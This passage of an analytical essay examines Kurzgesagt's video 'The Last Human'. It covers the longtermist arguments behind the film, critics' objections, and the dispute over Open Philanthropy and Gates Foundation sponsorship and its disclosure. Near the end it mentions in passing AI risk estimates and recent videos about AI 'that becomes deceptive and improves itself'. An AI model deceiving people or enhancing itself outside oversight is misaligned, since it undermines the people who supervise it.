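Tarsney deliberately sets p very low, at 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The million dollars then provides only 0.00012 healthy years for each year the effect lasts, so the effect would have to last about 83 million years on average to match the health programmes. The 800,000 years in the video's shortest scenario would yield 96 healthy years, about 1 per cent of what is needed. But when he raises p to 10⁻¹⁰ and assumes the solar system will one day contain 100 times as much well-being, the effect has to last only about 170 years. Nobody has enough evidence to choose confidently between these assumptions.

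Once Tarsney allows for this uncertainty, the existential risk work has the higher expected value, because even a small chance of a stable civilisation spread across the galaxy outweighs everything else. He concludes that the problem of prediction is serious but "not fatal". However, the advantage could depend on a combination of assumptions with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. Greaves and MacAskill illustrate the worry about such small probabilities with a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives on average, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people will die. They think a whole society can avoid relying on such small probabilities, but they are less sure that a single donor can.

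There is little direct evidence that anyone can steer the distant future. Rational Animations gives the example of Benjamin Franklin, who in 1790 left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia for funds that made their final payments 200 years later, but the shortest scenario in Kurzgesagt's video is 4,000 times as long. In *On the Prospects of Longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu (2024) argue that harming people is easier than benefiting them, so accidental effects on the future are more likely to be bad than good. This argument is a stronger objection to grand plans for shaping society than to looking for asteroids.

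Protecting the far future could have the best expected results without anyone having a duty to do it. Greaves and MacAskill therefore add a moral premise that people ought to choose one of the best options when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and no serious rights are at risk. In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, a chapter in the 2025 volume, Riedener objects that caring as much about far-future people as about contemporaries would make people's own lives less authentic and less meaningful. He still thinks people should probably do much more for the far future than they do now.

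### Whether longtermism neglects the living

The philosopher Émile Torres made the harshest version of this charge in two 2021 essays, for *Current Affairs* and *Aeon*. Torres argued that anyone who measures today's suffering against trillions of future lives will find it trivial, and could come to excuse almost any harm that doesn't threaten humanity's survival. As an example, Torres cited a passage in which Nick Bostrom called even the worst disasters of the past "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, the *New Republic*'s review of MacAskill's book, made a related complaint: because money and talent are limited, work for the distant future requires sacrifices now. Torres, Setiya and the *New Republic* were criticising longtermism in general rather than *The Last Human*, and Torres's essays came out before the video.

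Part of the dispute is about what longtermists believe. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, a reply to Torres, defined longtermism as the view that the long-term future is *a* key moral priority. *A Harmful Idea*, a rebuttal of that reply, called the definition "very misleading". Torres's objection is serious against strong longtermism but has much less force against this modest definition, which allows for other priorities. Greaves and MacAskill deny that the future could justify atrocities, and they leave open the possibility of a limit on how much morality can demand. But those protections come from their views about rights and duties, not from the arithmetic.

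In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, another chapter in the 2025 volume, Shulman and Thornley accept part of the criticism. They say the argument from the number of future people "overshoots". In the example of the ten people, survival would still be the better outcome on the total view even if securing it cut the well-being of everyone alive from 80 points to 10. No democratic government could adopt such a policy, and Shulman and Thornley don't want one to.

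In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They use Toby Ord's estimates for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI to calculate a 17 per cent chance over the next century of a disaster that kills at least 5 billion people. If the risk is the same in every decade, an average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a disaster within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. Cutting that risk by a tenth would save about 340,000 Americans alive today, in expectation. Max Roser, the founder of Our World in Data, made the same point more briefly in *The future is vast* (2022), an essay that counts future people much as the video does.

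Ord's estimates are partly guesswork, and the figure for AI is the most speculative of the three. But the argument could still hold if the true risk were a tenth as high, because an American would still be about as likely to die in a global catastrophe as in a car accident, and governments spend heavily on road safety. Setiya, who rejects the longtermists' mathematics, also accepts that people may be doing much less than they should about pandemics and nuclear war.

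The interests of people alive today give little reason to fund some projects a longtermist might want, such as refuges built mainly to help civilisation recover after most people have died. Shulman and Thornley think governments should pay for such projects only when citizens are willing to fund them, so longtermists would have to persuade the public.

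## Whether the sponsorship shaped the message

In December 2022, six months after *The Last Human* came out, a YouTuber called The Hated One accused Kurzgesagt in a video of being "a major tool for propaganda" for its billionaire sponsors. He estimated that the studio had received $7 million from billionaires' funds, twice the $3.5 million he thought it had ever earned from supporters on the crowdfunding site Patreon. In the video's description, which saiv46 reposted as *How Kurzgesagt Cooks #Propaganda For Billionaires*, he denied that Kurzgesagt had ever been a small channel that lived almost entirely on its viewers' money. He wrote that billionaires "began lining up" as soon as the studio incorporated, and that they turned a business with five employees into one with dozens.

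His case is strongest where a sponsor had an interest in what a film said. Daily Tidings' *How the Gates Foundation and Kurzgesagt Provide Propaganda for a Curious Internet*, an unsigned article that retells the accusation, gives the example of a 2016 video about parasites. The Gates Foundation sponsored the video, which credited drug companies with giving treatments away. The author objects that the companies had neglected these diseases for years because treating them was unprofitable. The author also complains that Kurzgesagt takes many of its figures from Our World in Data, which the foundation funds too, and that Kurzgesagt praised carbon capture, in which Bill Gates has invested. If this is right, viewers mistook a sponsor's opinion, backed by figures from another organisation the sponsor funds, for independent science.

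The Hated One seems to have said little about longtermism. The half of his source list that he put in the video's description has roughly 40 entries, mostly about tropical diseases, the Gates Foundation, global poverty and carbon capture, and none about longtermism or *The Last Human*. Daily Tidings mentions Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy, only once.

Yet most of the money in the accusation came from Open Philanthropy. The first two Open Philanthropy contracts that The Hated One cited totalled about $5.6 million, or 80 per cent of his $7 million figure. The Gates Foundation's 2015 grant was $570,000. He therefore spent most of his effort on the smaller funder, and his examples provide little evidence of what Open Philanthropy got for its money.

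### Kurzgesagt's income

Kurzgesagt replied on Reddit on 23 January 2023. It said that 65 per cent of its income from 2020 to 2022 had come from viewers, through merchandise, Patreon and YouTube advertising, and 24 per cent from sponsorships and grants. It also said that it does all its research itself and that every deal it has signed rules out editorial influence.

The Hated One stood by the accusation in a response on Reddit. He linked to both statements at the top of his video's description, but left the propaganda accusation and the $7 million estimate below them.

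AmarkuntheGatherer, an anonymous commenter on the dispute, distrusted Kurzgesagt's figures and thought it had picked the three-year period arbitrarily. The choice did help the studio in one way, because the 49-month Gates grant, which started in November 2015, would have run out around the end of 2019, just before the period began. But the period includes the first year of Open Philanthropy's money, so it is reasonable for judging *The Last Human*.

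On 28 March 2023, Kurzgesagt gave a longer account in a ten-minute video, *How We Make Money on YouTube with 20M Subs*. This time it covered eight years. The right-hand column below comes from Video Highlight's summary of the video.

| Source of income | 2020–2022 | Eight years to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers | 65% | 62% (shop 40%, YouTube advertising 13%, Patreon 9%) |
| Sponsors and grants | 24%, including commercial sponsors | 10% from institutions (Open Philanthropy 5%, Gates organisations 3%, others 2%) |
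| Everything else | 11% | 28%, including any commercial sponsors |

"Everything else" presumably includes animation for clients, which was the studio's main income in its early years, and money that German public broadcasters paid its German channel.

These figures weaken The Hated One's comparison, because Patreon was a small part of what viewers paid. If his $3.5 million from Patreon was 9 per cent of the studio's income, the total was about $39 million. The shop would then have brought in about $15.6 million, more than twice his figure for billionaires' money. Open Philanthropy's 5 per cent would be about $1.9 million, a third of what it had agreed to pay in the first two contracts. Perhaps much of the money had yet to arrive, or his Patreon estimate was too low.

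An eight-year average also understates the importance of a recent funder. Open Philanthropy signed its first contract in December 2021. If a quarter of the eight years' income and nearly all of Open Philanthropy's payments came in 2022, the funder would have supplied about 20 per cent of Kurzgesagt's income that year. Kurzgesagt hasn't published the real figure. At 20 per cent, the studio could probably have survived without Open Philanthropy, but it would have had a good reason to keep the funder happy.

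### Who controlled the script

According to Video Highlight, Kurzgesagt said in the March video that its contracts let sponsors suggest a broad topic, such as global health or climate change, but not influence the details or conclusions. Outsiders can't check this, because neither Kurzgesagt nor Open Philanthropy has published the contracts. But Daily Tidings also offers no draft, email or employee testimony showing that a sponsor changed a script.

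Even with a ban on editing, a studio that hopes for another contract may avoid conclusions its funder would dislike, without anyone asking it to. Kurzgesagt expected more work from Open Philanthropy. At the end of *The Last Human*, according to Coconote's transcript, *The Future of Humanity*, the narrator says that the funder's values "align with ours in many fundamental ways" and that the two will work together on more projects. Open Philanthropy signed another contract the following year.

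But the narrator may have been telling the truth about their values. Kurzgesagt says it wants to make people feel optimistic, so a hopeful film about the far future is an obvious thing for it to make. The channel also had a recognisable outlook before Open Philanthropy's money could have had much effect. Mell-Taylor (2022), in *The Inescapable Neoliberal Bias Behind 'Kurzgesagt — In a Nutshell'*, praised the channel's research but argued that its worldview favoured market-based solutions to humanity's biggest problems. The essay came out in January 2022, a month after the first contract and five months before *The Last Human*. Earlier sponsors may still have influenced that worldview, since the Gates Foundation had been funding videos for years.

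The script offers modest evidence that Open Philanthropy didn't dictate it. The narrator talks about nuclear weapons, asteroids, climate change and diseases that spread around the world in days, but he never mentions AI, even though Open Philanthropy lists risks from advanced AI as one of its focus areas. A funder writing its own advertisement would probably have included one of its main causes, though it might have left AI out to avoid frightening or confusing a general audience.

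Kurzgesagt took advice from people close to longtermism. In its source document, it thanks three experts for their help with the script: Toby Newberry and Anders Sandberg of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and Korbinian Rüger, a researcher in practical philosophy and ethics at LMU Munich. Newberry had already written his own estimate of the number of future lives. The list includes none of longtermism's best-known critics, though Kurzgesagt may have consulted one without saying so.

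A critic could have helped most with the ending. The source document gives references for the age of human fossils, the number of births, the lifespan of stars and even whether *Homo erectus* hunted mammoths, but none for the claim that the unborn are "the most disenfranchised" group of people. This is the most disputed claim in the film, and a viewer who checked the sources would find no sign that philosophers disagree about it. Kurzgesagt could have omitted a reference without the sponsor asking, if it saw the film as a piece about population and astronomy whose closing moral seemed too obvious to need one.

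### Who chose the topic

The critics have a better case on the choice of topic. Open Philanthropy's description of the December 2021 contract mentions effective altruism and humanity's long-run future, and *The Last Human* fits it closely. Kurzgesagt's staff reviewed the description before it went online, so the studio knew how its funder was describing the work.

Kurzgesagt also advertises that sponsors can pay for a film on a subject they care about. On its page for prospective partners, it tells people who want to raise awareness of a topic that one of its videos is "an engaging and powerful tool to do so". *The Last Human* is the first of three examples on that page, followed by a film about nuclear weapons that the studio made with the International Committee of the Red Cross.

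This matters because much of a video's persuasive effect comes from its subject. A film that spends twelve minutes counting the people who may yet be born is unlikely to conclude that viewers should worry about something else. Kurzgesagt also can't make many videos. It told its Patreon supporters in 2021 that it spent about 1,200 hours on each one, so a funder who pays for some of them affects what millions of people hear about that year.

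Nobody has said publicly who first suggested *The Last Human*. Kurzgesagt says it often proposed the topics of its Gates-funded videos, but its project page for *The Last Human* says only that it and Open Philanthropy shared an interest in the far future. The studio might have planned the film for years and then found someone to pay for it. Even so, the money probably led Kurzgesagt to make more videos on longtermist subjects than it otherwise would have. That was the contract's published purpose, and just over €2.4 million is unlikely to have made no difference.

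### What viewers were told

Kurzgesagt disclosed the sponsorship. In the YouTube description, it says it made the video "in partnership with the Open Philanthropy Project", and on its website it uses the plainer word "sponsored".

Someone who only listened to the video would not have learned that Open Philanthropy sponsored it. After the conclusion, the narrator announces six new language channels and says that Open Philanthropy is supporting "this multi language expansion". He describes the funder as an organisation that tries to do as much good as possible and wants to spread awareness of science. He doesn't mention that it was paying for videos about humanity's long-run future, which is what a viewer would most need to know to judge the film.

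The same gap appears in Kurzgesagt's later accounts of the money. In its January 2023 statement, Kurzgesagt said it was using Open Philanthropy's funding for translations and TikTok videos. In the March video, according to Video Highlight, it said the money went only to specific projects, such as new channels in other languages. Both descriptions are true of part of the funding, but the published description of the first contract listed translation second, after creating videos on the funder's topics. Someone who knew only Kurzgesagt's version would think Open Philanthropy had mainly helped existing films reach more people.

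Under YouTube's *Add branded content restrictions & disclosure labels*, creators must declare any sponsorship by selecting a "paid promotion" option, which puts a label at the beginning of the video. YouTube's *Watching videos with paid product placements, sponsorships and endorsements* defines a sponsored video as one that a company has financed in whole or in part. If Kurzgesagt selected the option for *The Last Human*, viewers saw the label before the narration began, although the standard label doesn't name the sponsor. Transcripts and saved descriptions don't preserve these labels or any credits in the animation, so we can't tell from them what appeared on screen.

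The wider dispute included complaints about late disclosure. ChaoticNeutralCzech, another anonymous commenter, said that Kurzgesagt had named the sponsor of a climate video only on the end screen, where most people missed it. In *The Last Human*, the spoken mention also comes at the end, and it is about something else. The video's description names the sponsor, but the narrator could have told all viewers in one more sentence.

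Disclosure wouldn't have settled whether the film was right. Dr. Quadragon, who replied to saiv46's post, had loved the channel until the Gates-funded videos started appearing. Dr. Quadragon didn't think the funding made the videos' arguments wrong, but could no longer fully trust them. That is a sensible way to treat *The Last Human* too, since knowing who paid for it is a reason to check its argument.

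### Reactions to the message

The video has drawn very little published criticism. Early press coverage mostly repeated its argument with approval. Nerdist's *How to Make a Difference for the Last Human* described the share of all humans who are alive today as "wild". Upworthy's *When will the last human be born* suggested that believing the end is imminent might keep people from making crucial decisions about the future, though it also noted that birth rates were unlikely to stay the same.

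Two harsher critics targeted longtermism in general, not Kurzgesagt's film. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, discusses the wealthy donors behind the movement and calls criticism of their role correct but "desperately incomplete". The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder criticised longtermism on her YouTube channel. In the discussion *a critique of longtermism by popular youtube science channel*, one effective altruist called most of her video a "political hit job" but noted that she ended by agreeing that protecting the long-term future makes sense.

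The most direct objection came from viewers of the August video, some of whom complained that both films put too much emphasis on hypothetical future people and distracted from suffering in the present. *The Last Human* is more open to this objection than the August film, because its argument depends on the number of future people, whereas a collapse of civilisation would also be terrible for people alive now. Viewers also called the August film a public relations effort for MacAskill's book. That complaint doesn't apply to *The Last Human*, because its narrator doesn't promote a book.

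Effective altruists mostly liked *The Last Human*. In the comments on Lizka's post, one reader called it a motivational video for longtermists, and another was relieved to find YouTube viewers feeling inspired rather than sneering. Anton Rodenhauser admired how Kurzgesagt made longtermism seem uncontroversial and "not weird". He suggested that effective altruists might work at the studio and "steer them to create even more EA-aligned content". His suggestion is better evidence that one enthusiast thought the movement didn't yet have that kind of influence than that the movement planned to capture the channel. Rodenhauser didn't claim to speak for Open Philanthropy.

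William Kiely disliked that the film mentioned asteroids, climate change, nuclear weapons and disease but not "the elephant in the room--AI". He wondered whether Kurzgesagt had left it out for fear of spoiling the optimistic mood.

AI was a large omission by longtermists' own estimates, since AI safety was the only work in Greaves and MacAskill's comparison that beat bed nets at the video's lowest count. Including it would have shown viewers more accurately what many longtermists worry about, but it might also have made them doubt the whole argument. Many people in 2022 still thought of dangerous AI as science fiction, so leaving it out made the film easier to accept. Kurzgesagt seems to have covered the subject since then, because the analytics company OutlierKit includes AI that becomes deceptive and improves itself in its advice on imitating the channel's recent videos.
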